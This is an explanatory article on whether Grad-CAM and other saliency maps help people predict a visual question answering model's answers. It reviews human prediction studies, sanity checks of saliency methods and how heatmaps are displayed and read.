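# Do saliency maps such as Grad-CAM help people predict a vision model's answers?

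## What it means to predict a vision model, and why it matters

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a free-form question about it, such as "What time is it?", and returns an answer. Researchers have tried to make such models easier to understand by showing people what the answer depended on, most often with a saliency map, which is a heatmap over the image that shows which regions counted most towards the model's output. To test whether these maps make a model more predictable, researchers have people make predictions about it.

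To predict a vision model is to name the answer it will give, whether or not that answer is correct. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to predict how a 2016 visual question answering (VQA) model would answer "What time is it?" with 100 photos. The model typically answered with a period such as "daytime" rather than a clock time. If it answered "daytime" for a photo of a railway station whose clock reads 4:20, "4:20" would be the right answer to the question but the wrong prediction.

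Researchers can give someone predicting a model's answer several kinds of help. A saliency map for the answer "daytime" might be brightest over the sky. Grad-CAM, the method behind many of these maps, computes one for a chosen output from the gradients and activations of a network's convolutional layer. An attention map looks similar, but it displays weights that the model itself uses to compute its answer. Some models have an attention layer that puts these weights on image regions or on the words of the question. Text explanations come in two main forms. Related question-answer pairs list the model's answers to similar questions about the same photo ("Is it sunny?", "yes"). A free-text explanation is a reason that a model writes to accompany its answer, for instance that the sky is bright.

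### The model's answer and the right answer

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called the general form of this test forward simulation. A person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Researchers also run the test without the explanation to see how well people predict unaided.

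For VQA, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used two tasks. In knowledge prediction, the person predicts the model's exact answer, even if that answer is wrong. The 2016 model could choose only from a fixed list of 1,000 answers. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier preprint of the same work, describes a drop-down menu containing all of them. In failure prediction, the person predicts only whether the model will answer correctly, and does not see the model's answer because they could then check it against the photo.

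The tasks require different knowledge. Someone who knows that a model miscounts crowds may do well at failure prediction without knowing which wrong number the model will give. Knowledge prediction also works on pairs where failure prediction makes no sense. If the question is "What color is the umbrella?" and the photo contains no umbrella, no answer is correct, but the 2016 model still had to output one (its most common answer to that question was "black"). Chandrasekaran and colleagues included many such mismatched pairs in knowledge prediction to reveal the model's habits.

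People find it hard to set their own answer aside when they predict a model's. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) showed this with text instead of images in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to answer any question about a passage by picking the first place where the question's last word occurs. Participants tried to predict the model's answer and saw its real answer after every attempt. Without explanations, they picked the model's answer only 16% of the time and the true answer 48% of the time. For a BERT model with normal training, they picked the model's answer 45% of the time and the true answer 46% of the time. An accurate model is therefore a poor test of whether people understand it, because someone who ignores the model and gives their own answer looks much like someone who understands it. The finding is more about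 people's habits than BERT's, and there is no obvious reason why a newer model would change it.

The 2016 VQA model is long out of date. Its successors, vision-language models, are general models that take images and text and reply in text, and they do answer with clock times. Their errors can be just as regular, and anyone who has seen a model repeat an error a few times can predict the next one. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of real clock photos, and GPT-5 for 20%, although the team had avoided photos of clocks showing that time. Advertisements usually show clocks at ten past ten, and the team suspects that the models learned the answer from such pictures. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) contains a similar case, in which a model answered "Paris" for an Eiffel Tower in Beijing.

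The particular habits change from one model to the next, though. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right about half the time. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) gives indirect evidence on later models, because it uses GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to grade AI-generated pictures of clocks. For times on the quarter hour, GPT-5.6 read both hands as close to the requested time in 72% of the pictures, and human annotators did so in 75% of a smaller sample. For other times, the GPT-5.6 figure dropped to 51%, while a specialised clock-reading network stayed at 78%. This gap suggests that GPT-5.6 may still misread less common times, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

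### Liking, trusting, predicting and doing

Studies of explanations measure at least four things, and readers easily mistake a result about one for a result about another. A study may measure whether people like an explanation (find it clear or sufficient), whether they trust the model more after seeing it, whether they predict the model better, or whether a person and a model together do a shared task better, which is called team performance. Doshi-Velez and Kim drew similar distinctions in 2017. They listed choosing the better of two explanations and simulating the model as separate experiments, and distinguished both from tests on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. They considered these real-task tests the most direct evidence and also the most expensive.

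In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured whether people liked and trusted saliency maps, but not whether the maps helped them predict a classifier's output or use it for a task. They changed how they trained image classifiers to get cleaner maps, then showed 60 pairs of an image and a map to each of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification based on the map. Maps from a normally trained classifier averaged 2.08 for sufficiency and 2.02 for trust. Maps from a classifier trained to withstand tampered images, with an extra smoothing step, averaged 3.33 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of participants chose the smoothed version as the easiest to understand.

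In the same paper, the normally trained classifier was right on 90.9% of untampered images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos and one of the study's two image sets. The smoothed classifier was right on 80.8%. The students gave higher trust ratings to the smoothed classifier, although it was wrong about twice as often on these images. They were not being careless, since they judged single images without knowing which model each map came from, and the smoothed classifier does cope far better with tampering. But a rise in trust is not evidence that people have learnt when a model is right.

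High ratings for an explanation don't necessarily mean that it helps people predict a model, either. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected ratings and predictions from undergraduates, using neural networks that classified film reviews and income records. The students' ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them predict the model's output on an edited input. Explanations that combined several methods were among the best liked but brought no clear gain in prediction. The experiment used no images, so the result may not hold for heatmaps, but it is a reason to test prediction directly rather than rely on ratings.

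Predicting a model's answers well also does not always mean performing well with its help. If a model reads X-rays better than its user does, the pair will do well when she accepts every answer, even if she cannot predict any of its failures. But a user who can predict every failure gains little if she has no other way to get the right answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured prediction and left its effect on team performance to future work.

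### When someone needs the answer

A task is goal-driven when the person needs the model's answer for something beyond the test itself, and so must know when to rely on it. Suppose a blind traveller with a train to catch points her phone at the station clock, and the assistant answers "10:10". She cannot check this against the picture. If she knows that the model gives "10:10" for most clocks, she knows the answer carries almost no information about the time, and she will ask a passer-by. She is doing knowledge prediction in reverse, using the answer to infer what the image probably contains. The 2017 preprint suggested that people who are good at knowledge prediction would also be good at this reverse task, but reported no test of this.

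*Believing without Seeing* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants saw a vision-language model's answer and some context, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. User accuracy is the share of these judgements that were right, excluding "unsure" replies. Over-reliance is the share of cases in which participants believed a wrong answer, and under-reliance is the share in which they rejected a correct one.

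In failure prediction, by contrast, the person sees the photo but not the model's answer. This tests whether she knows which kinds of photo the model tends to get wrong. That knowledge helps the traveller only to the extent that she can tell, without seeing the picture, that it is one of those kinds. A radiologist can tell more easily because she looks at the same scan as the model, but she may then be able to check the answer herself and have less need to predict anything.

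### What a prediction score has to beat

A percentage score alone is weak evidence of how well someone understands a model. In an invented test, a model is asked "Is it raining?" about 20 photos. It answers "no" 16 times and "yes" 4 times. It is right on 14 photos and wrong on 6, answering "no" for five rainy scenes and "yes" for one dry one.

In knowledge prediction, a person who looks at each photo and answers truthfully scores 70%, because the model is right on 14 of the 20 photos. A person who always guesses "no" without looking scores 80%. Someone who studies the model carefully and scores 75% still does worse than this constant guess.

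In failure prediction, always guessing "correct" scores 70%. Suppose that another participant, Ana, spots four of the six failures but wrongly expects failure on three of the 14 successes. She scores 15 out of 20, or 75%, only five points more. A fairer comparison averages the share of successes and the share of failures that each person predicts correctly. Ana's average is about 73% (from 11/14 and 4/6), while the constant guesser gets every success and no failures, for an average of 50%. The table also shows what would happen if each of them acted on their guesses.

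| | Right overall | Average over successes and failures | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Ana | 75% | 73% | 10% | 15% |

Which of them does better in practice depends on how much harm a mistake does. Ana's extra checking is worth the effort when a wrong answer means a missed tumour, though constant guessing may be good enough when the only consequence is a wet coat.

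The baselines in the real studies follow the same pattern. In a first survey for the 2017 preprint, people with no experience of the model scored 59.88% at failure prediction, below the 61.52% they would have scored by always guessing "correct". Averaged over the model's successes and failures, their score was 54.24% against a baseline of 50%, so they did know something. For knowledge prediction, the 2018 paper used seven questions. The model's most common answer overall was "no", and a person who always guessed it would score 13.4%. "No" is a natural answer to only one of the seven questions, "Is it raining?", so this strategy could be expected to score at most about 14.3%. The model must therefore have answered "no" to that question for nearly every photo, whether or not it showed rain. Guessing the most common answer to each question separately raises the score to 31.43%, while picking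 at random from 1,000 answers would give 0.1%. "Better than chance" is therefore a very low bar here, since a participant who scored 25% would do 250 times better than chance but still worse than someone who guessed the most common answer to each question.

To credit a saliency map with an improvement, researchers also need a comparison group that sees the same photos and gets the same practice without the map. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases on which the model was right and wrong, so that people could not score well just by giving the correct answer. They also showed explanations only while people were learning, never on the test items, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. González and colleagues object to leaving explanations out of the test. They argue that people then have to learn a model's behaviour from a few examples and apply it unaided, which may be too hard,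 and that people rely on their own beliefs instead. Both concerns are valid for heatmaps. Grad-CAM computes its map from the answer that the person is supposed to guess. If a photo shows a cat and a dog and the question is "What kind of animal is this?", a red patch over the cat nearly reveals the model's answer.

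## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap, and what the heatmap leaves out

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, image models that slide small filters over a photo. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the photo contains the filter's pattern. The patterns are simple in early layers, such as edges, but in the last convolutional layer they can be parts of objects, and the grid still records roughly where those parts are. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) therefore used the last layer to show which regions of the photo support a chosen output.

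### From an answer's score to a heatmap

The calculation begins with the choice of an output c, for instance the class "dog", and the network's score for it, yᶜ. The next step is to find out how much each feature map Aᵏ matters to that score (the k is a label, not a power). For each cell of the grid, the gradient ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ measures how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose a little. The average of these gradients over all Z cells is the feature map's weight:

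aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

In a grid of four cells with gradients of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, for example, the weight is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies every feature map by its weight and adds up the results cell by cell. It then sets negative totals to zero, a step called ReLU:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ)

A negative total means the region counts against the output, often because it shows something else. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU, the error rate in a test of locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%. For the 2014 network VGG-16, the heatmap is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photo by blending neighbouring cells. Fine detail is lost at this resolution, which the team suspected was why the maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

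A VQA model with a fixed list of answers scores each one, so any answer can serve as c, though researchers usually use the model's top answer. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a 2015 VQA model about the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The map for "red" was brightest over the lower, red part, the map for "yellow" was brightest over the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

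An attention map would have been the same for "red" and "yellow", because a typical attention layer sets its weights from the photo and the question, before the model has an answer. Both kinds of map can be made for the same model. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, also applied Grad-CAM to a 2016 VQA model with its own attention layers.

### One heatmap for two answers

Suppose a model has just two feature maps, A1 and A2, each a 2×2 grid, and a photo shows a brown dog in the top left corner. Someone asks the model "What animal is this?" and then "What colour is it?", and it answers "dog" and "brown". The model processes the photo separately from the question, so A1 and A2 stay the same and only their weights differ. For "dog" the weights are 0.5 and −1, and for "brown" they are 0.25 and 0.

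| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "dog": 0.5 × A1 − 1 × A2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| "dog" after ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "brown": 0.25 × A1 + 0 × A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "brown" after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either map after rescaling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling divides each map by its largest value, so the brightest cell is always 1. The two finished heatmaps are identical, so a viewer can see that the top left corner mattered, but not whether it led to "dog", to "brown" or to a wrong answer such as "cat".

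The heatmap also no longer shows that the corner's value for "dog" was twice its value for "brown", or that the bottom right corner counted against "dog". The usual heatmap omits regions that count against an output, but Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a variant that highlights them by reversing the sign of the gradients.

A clear heatmap for an answer also doesn't mean that the model is likely to give that answer. In a short companion paper, also titled *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) describe a photo of a volcano that VGG-16 labelled "sandbar", although the map for "volcano" still picked out the volcano. For the full paper, the team altered a photo of a dog and a cat so slightly that people could not see the difference. VGG-16 then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" (the dog's breed) a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for "boxer" still lay on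 the dog. The paper presents this as a strength, because the method still found the dog after the network had been fooled, but it is a weakness for someone trying to predict the network's answer, who could not tell from the map that "boxer" was so unlikely.

Location alone can still be useful when it is surprising. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on image-search pictures in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The heatmaps were bright over faces and hair instead of coats and stethoscopes. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. They did not check whether someone could have found the problem without heatmaps, by noticing that the misclassified people included female doctors and male nurses.

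### What participants could tell from the first maps

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with online workers. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, which makes a sharper picture by multiplying the heatmap by the output of an older method, Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation shows fine detail, such as a cat's stripes, but it does so for every object in the photo, whichever class the researcher chooses.

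In one study, the team took photos that contained exactly two kinds of object and made a visualization for each class. They asked 43 workers which class each visualization was for. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%, so Grad-CAM did add information about the class, though workers still got nearly four in ten wrong.

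In the other study, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, a less accurate network from 2012. The team used only photos that both networks had classified correctly, and showed workers the shared answer and one picture from each network. Workers rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Workers could therefore pick out the better network from the pictures alone, but most of that ability did not depend on Grad-CAM.

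Neither task required participants to predict an unseen answer, unlike later tests of knowledge prediction. In the study of classes, the researchers chose the class each picture was made to explain, whether or not the network would have output it, and both candidates were visible in the photo. In the comparison of networks, the answer was shown on the screen.

### Whether the map depends on the model

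People can learn about a model from a heatmap only if the heatmap reflects what the model does. Selvaraju and colleagues checked this by covering patches of a photo one at a time and recording how much the network's score changed. They then ranked the patches by score change and by brightness on the heatmap, and compared the two rankings. Over 2,510 photos, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM matched the score changes better than the older methods did, but the agreement was weak.

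Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that a method should pass before anyone relies on it. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained another network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared its maps with those of the properly trained network. If the maps barely differ in either test, they can't be showing what the network has learned.

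Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. On Inception v3, a 2015 network, the maps from the two failed methods looked much the same even after the team randomised all the network's weights. The team compared such methods to an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in any photo without using a trained model. The outlines look convincing because they fall on the object that a viewer already considers important. This weakens the two human studies from 2016, since the sharp pictures the workers saw came from a variant that failed.

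Grad-CAM passed the test, but by SSIM, a measure of how alike two pictures look, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be partly because coarse, smooth patches resemble each other, but a viewer comparing the maps by eye could also have trouble telling them apart.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the 2018 results depend on the choice of images. If a photo contains a single centred object, even a random network may produce a map that highlights it, and the trained network's map will look similar because it correctly highlights the same object. They built pairs of small photos, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photo determined the label. On these pairs, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photo for the trained network and both photos for a random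 one, so it passed the check. They did not test Grad-CAM, but they conclude that nearly every method can pass on suitable images, which would make a pass weak evidence for any method, including Grad-CAM.

Researchers have nevertheless kept using the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to models that find and label several objects in a photo. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test with random weights to HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. HiT's maps changed a great deal, which the paper takes as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. The test can't establish this, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the weights do.

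### Heatmaps for transformers and vision-language models

HiT is a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them through attention layers. Most current vision models are transformers, and researchers have adapted Grad-CAM to them or replaced it with methods that use the attention layers. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on CLIP (2021) and SigLIP (2023). Both models turn an image and a text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and score how well the two match. They don't generate answers, so the heatmap's target is a text prompt such as "dog" and the score is the strength of the match.

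To test the methods, the team made two maps for each photo, one for an object in it and one for an object not in it. The score below is 100 if the pixels of the real object are brighter than all other pixels in both maps, and 50 if brightness carries no information.

| Method | What the map combines | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last-layer activations, weighted by gradients | 65.4 | 67.1 |
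| LeGrad | Gradients of the attention weights, averaged over all layers | 79.6 | 74.4 |
| CheferCAM | Attention weights times their gradients, carried through all layers | 77.6 | 55.5 |
| AttentionCAM | Attention weights times their gradients, last layer only | 52.7 | 80.5 |

Grad-CAM was mediocre on both models. AttentionCAM's results are more worrying because it was the best method on SigLIP and close to useless on CLIP. A method that gives readable maps for one model may fail on another. Bilgiç and colleagues also repeated a form of the covering test on CLIP. They restored a blurred photo in order of the map's brightness, then blurred a clear photo in the same order. The difference between the two results should be near zero for a random order and large for a faithful map. It was 3.96 points for Grad-CAM and 6.60 for LeGrad.

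Many of these maps highlight part of an image even when the named object is absent. A map for "sheep" may cover a horse. Bilgiç and colleagues attribute this to overlap between text embeddings. The names of 1,000 common image classes had an average similarity of 0.59, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. If "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.6, and the map changes in proportion to the embedding, then the map for "cat" contains the map for "dog" at 60% strength, plus whatever is particular to "cat". Rescaling can make the "dog" part look as bright as a real match. The proportionality holds only approximately for some methods, and the measured link is modest. The correlation between the similarity of two concepts and the amount of false highlighting was 0.35 for Grad-CAM and lower for the other methods.

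To fix this, they remove from the prompt's embedding whatever it shares with a list of related concepts before making the heatmap. They tested this correction on 200 participants, who saw heatmaps without knowing the prompts used to make them. The team made 1,500 heatmaps from 50 photos, each with at least two objects, using five methods with and without the correction. Each participant judged 30 heatmaps, plus one as an attention check. For each heatmap, participants chose which of two objects in the photo the model was focusing on, or "none of them", and rated their confidence. They then learned the right answer and rated how well the heatmap had worked.

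The correction raised accuracy, confidence and the ratings of the heatmaps. The choice of method also significantly affected all three. But the list of concepts for each photo contained only the two visible objects and one absent object. This made the task easier than ordinary use, where nobody supplies such a list. The study is the closest modern counterpart to the 2016 test of classes and has the same limit, because participants identified a prompt the researchers had chosen rather than an answer the model had given.

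This limit matters more for vision-language models that reply in text. Bilgiç and colleagues also tried their correction on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model, but their maps covered only the encoder. For a given prompt, the heatmap would be the same whatever LLaVA-1.5 replied, so it cannot show how the language model used the image.

### How the drawing changes the reading

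A heatmap starts as a grid of numbers, and what people see depends on how those numbers are displayed. If the values over a dog's tail are 0.4, a mask that shows only values above 0.5 cuts the tail off, while a threshold of 0.3 includes it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied such choices with 90 participants and Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-50, a 2015 network. A third of the participants saw the maps as masks, a third as contour lines and a third as coloured heatmaps. In each of 60 rounds, they saw nine versions of the same map, drawn with different thresholds or colour ranges, and selected those that captured an outlined object well.

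When a map overlapped little with the object, the drawing style made little difference to how many versions participants accepted. As the overlap grew, that number rose faster with contours and heatmaps than with masks. An increase of 0.1 in overlap (on a scale from 0 to 1) added about 0.8 accepted versions out of nine for heatmaps and 0.4 for masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant with heatmaps accepted six versions, apparently disregarding the dimmer colours around the animal. A participant with masks accepted only three, because a mask shows weak and strong values the same way.

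Participants also accepted maps that spilled over the object's edges more readily than maps that covered only part of it, and they preferred a sharp contrast between bright and dark areas. Both preferences could mislead someone trying to work out the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that the model's answer may be "grass" when the patch covers a beagle and some of the lawn, even though the patch looks like a good map of a beagle.

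## The experiments that set familiarity against heatmaps

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether seeing heatmaps or examples of a model's answers helped online workers predict how it would answer new questions. Workers predicted much better after fifty examples with feedback, but Grad-CAM heatmaps, attention maps and the model's confidence made no measurable difference. The team released a preprint in 2017 and published a conference paper with extra experimental conditions in 2018.

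### A model with strong habits

The team nicknamed their model Vicki. It was a 2016 co-attention model, meaning it had attention layers for both the photo and the words of the question. It was trained on 248,349 question-photo pairs and could output only the 1,000 most common answers in that training set. On test-standard, an official VQA test set, it scored 62.2%, compared with 83.3% for people. Its score was the best of any model when it was published, and the 2017 preprint still described it as competitive.

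The model's mistakes followed patterns. It had no explicit way of counting, so it often answered "2" to questions beginning "How many". It was very likely to answer "white" to a question about colour. If the question was about a small object, such as a soda can, it might name the dominant colour of the whole photo. When asked "What color is the grass?" about a set of photos with no grass, it answered "blue", the main colour of each scene. When asked "What does the sign say?", it answered "banana" if bananas were the most prominent thing in the photo. It also made little use of the end of a question. According to the preprint, it settled on its answer after half the question in 49% of cases.

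The preprint opens with two surveys of people who had never seen the model. In the failure prediction survey, 88 workers judged 1,000 question-photo pairs. They predicted success 75.46% of the time, but the model was right on only 61.52% of the pairs. They were especially optimistic about questions whose answer was a number, which VQA models of the time handled poorly.

The published averages allow a closer look at this optimism. Let h be the share of the model's successes for which workers predicted success, and f the share of its failures for which they also predicted success. Their overall rate of predicting success gives one equation, and their average score over successes and failures (54.24%) gives another:

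0.6152h + 0.3848f = 0.7546

(h + 1 − f)/2 = 0.5424

The solution is h ≈ 0.79 and f ≈ 0.70, so workers expected the model to succeed on about 70% of the pairs it got wrong.

The knowledge prediction survey had 173 workers and another 1,000 pairs, 300 of which combined a photo with a random question. Workers named the model's exact answer 24.81% of the time. Always guessing "yes", the model's most common answer in this survey, would have been right 15.79% of the time.

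### Fifty photos with feedback

For the main experiment, the team chose seven questions that occur often in the dataset: what kind of animal is in the photo, what time it is, what the people are doing, whether it is raining, what room it is, how many people there are and what colour the umbrella is. Each worker got one question with 100 different photos, so that any pattern in the model's answers would be easier to notice. The first 50 photos were for training and the other 50 for the test.

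Workers in the feedback groups made a prediction for each training photo and immediately learnt the outcome. In failure prediction, this was whether the model had answered correctly, and in knowledge prediction, it was the model's answer. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier photos, but they could not change earlier predictions. They got no feedback during the test. Workers in the other groups went through the same 100 photos without learning the outcomes.

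The failure prediction photos came from question-photo pairs in the dataset, so someone had asked each question about its photo. For knowledge prediction, the team drew photos at random, so many didn't match their questions. Earlier research had found that about 79% of random pairings in this dataset make no sense. The share may have been lower here, because questions such as "Is it raining?" and "What time is it?" suit many photos.

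The sessions took about 10 minutes for failure prediction and 24 minutes for knowledge prediction. Workers earned $3 plus a score-based bonus that averaged $0.44. Nobody could take part twice, because they would already have known the model from the first session. This made every group expensive to fill, and small groups limit what can be concluded about heatmaps from the study.

The average scores on the 50 test photos were as follows.

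| | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.29% (always "correct") | 31.43% (commonest answer to each question) |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback raised accuracy by 13.09 percentage points in failure prediction and by 29.84 in knowledge prediction, where the average worker went from about 11 right answers out of 50 to about 26.

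### What the workers learnt

Part of the gain in knowledge prediction came from learning which words the model used, such as "daytime" instead of a clock time. Even with feedback, one worker complained about losing points over the difference between "night" and "night time". The rise from 21.27% to 51.11% therefore overstates how much people learnt about how the model handled photos.

The constant guess of 31.43% is a better baseline. Workers with feedback scored nearly 20 points higher, so they must have learnt to connect particular answers with what was in the photo. Their comments support this. One noticed that the model tended to answer "noon" or "morning" if there was food in the picture, and others noticed that it named the most prominent object or the dominant colour.

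Workers with feedback also seem to have learnt quickly. They averaged 49.3% over the 50 training photos, almost as high as in the test. If they had improved steadily from about 21% to 51%, their training average would have been closer to 36%. So most of the improvement probably came early, and fewer than 50 examples might have been enough.

The result for failure prediction is harder to interpret, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't report how accurate workers would have been on each question if they had always made the same prediction. Each worker saw only one question and could soon tell whether the model usually got it right. Suppose, for illustration, that the model answered the seven questions correctly on 92, 80, 75, 66, 50, 25 and 20 of the 100 photos. This gives the study's average of 58.29%. Workers who always predicted "correct" on the first five questions and "wrong" on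 the last two would average 74% without looking at the photos.

The real rates were probably less extreme. The team also trained a small neural network to predict the model's failures from features of the question and the photo. It scored only 65%, even though it could learn from about 81,000 examples how often the model was right on each kind of question. The overall difficulty of the workers' question may explain some of their 13 points, but probably not most of them.

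The papers also describe two researchers who did a shorter version of failure prediction without feedback. The one who worked on VQA scored 80%, and the other, who worked on computer vision but not VQA, scored 60%. This fits the idea that experience with such models helps, but two people could easily differ by that much for other reasons.

### Why more examples at once did not help

If people learn from patterns, showing them the patterns directly might teach them better. The 2017 preprint describes a test of this idea using montages. Instead of single photos, 14 workers trained on sets of 4 to 16 photos that shared a question and the model's answer to it. They guessed that answer and then saw it. The test was the same as before, with one photo at a time.

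| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Single photos with feedback | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| Montages with feedback | 68.7% | 41.6% |

Montages made the training much easier but the test results worse. The team attributes the worse results to workers looking for what the photos in a montage had in common and missing the details they would need to judge a photo by itself. The group was small and the preprint gives no significance test for the difference, so the 9.5-point drop could be partly chance. But the contrast with training is a useful warning to anyone designing explanations that people may guess answers easily with a display and still not learn anything they can use without it.

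How much people gain from examples also depends on the model. In informal studies, the team found that workers' skill at predicting one VQA model carried over to another, though the preprint gives no figures. But current vision-language models may offer less to learn. In the BAAI FlagEval Team's clock test, the habit of answering "10:10" was much weaker in GPT-5 than in Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A model that replies in free text can also answer that the photo contains no umbrella, which Vicki could not do. The size of the 2017 gains therefore reflects a model that was unusually easy to learn.

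### Adding the explanations

The team tested three explanations, each shown with the photo and the question. One was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers hidden. Another was a pair of attention maps, one over the photo and one over the words of the question, with a legend for the colours. The third was a Grad-CAM heatmap for the answer the model was most confident in.

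In the 2017 version, workers saw the explanations during both training and testing and got feedback during training, so they could learn what a certain kind of heatmap usually meant. They did no better in either task than workers who got only feedback, and they did slightly worse in knowledge prediction. The team remarked that even they had found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. One worker who had both explanations and feedback commented that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly".

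Grad-CAM maps did not measurably help workers guess the model's answers. This result is more striking because a map can reveal the answer.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues added two arrangements in their 2018 paper. In one, workers saw the explanation with feedback during training but not in the test. This would show whether heatmaps help people form a better idea of the model, even if they are a distraction during the test. The researchers found no significant difference from feedback alone.

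In the other, workers got no feedback and saw the explanation only in the test, a setup the preprint had left for future work. The 2017 result didn't show whether heatmaps could help newcomers, because its workers had already seen 50 examples and might have known whatever a heatmap could tell them. But the explanations did not significantly help newcomers either. These workers had plenty of room to improve, because people without feedback scored about ten points lower in knowledge prediction than they would have by always choosing the most common answers.

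The newcomers' task was harder in one respect, because they got no feedback. They could not learn, for example, that a scattered heatmap often goes with a wrong answer, so they had to work out what the map meant from the map itself. Most people who see a heatmap outside an experiment also get no feedback, which makes the test more realistic.

### What a program could get from the same information

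A null result could mean that an explanation contains no useful information or that people cannot extract it. To give some idea of which is more likely, the table compares the workers' scores with those of several automatic predictors, most of them small neural networks, that the team trained to predict failures.

| Predictor | Information used | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | None | 58.29% |
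| Simple threshold | The model's confidence in its top answer | 60% |
| Neural network | The five highest confidences | 61.43% |
| Workers without feedback | Question and photo | 62.66% |
| Neural network | Question and image features | 65% |
| Neural network | Question features and Grad-CAM heatmap | 73.14% |
| Workers with feedback | Question, photo and 50 examples | 75.75% |
| Neural network | Probabilities of all 1,000 answers | 81% |

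The bar chart of confidences looks like a poor explanation. Even a network trained on tens of thousands of examples could do little with the five highest confidences, and there is no reason to expect people to do better. The 81% from the full list of probabilities shows that there is much more information in which answers are likely. The preprint suggests that this network's own estimate might be worth showing to people, but the team did not try it.

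With Grad-CAM, by contrast, the score rose from 65% to 73.14% when the team replaced the image features with the heatmap. The heatmaps seem to have contained information about the model's failures that workers failed to use. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the 73.14% must come from the question, but the papers report no score for the question features alone. Ordinary image features may also have been a poor input for such a small network. In addition, the network had about 81,000 training examples, while workers had 50.

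The team says it included the automatic results only to put the human scores in perspective, and that it draws no conclusions about the relative abilities of people and programs.

### How small a benefit could the study have missed?

"No statistically significant difference" can mean that the heatmap had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The preprint had two workers for each of its seven questions in each condition, or 14 workers per group.

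Statisticians express the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary around their average. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With n = 14, the result is 2.8 × 0.378 ≈ 1.06. The formula assumes the spread of scores is known. Having to estimate it from 28 people raises the figure to about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change to a display.

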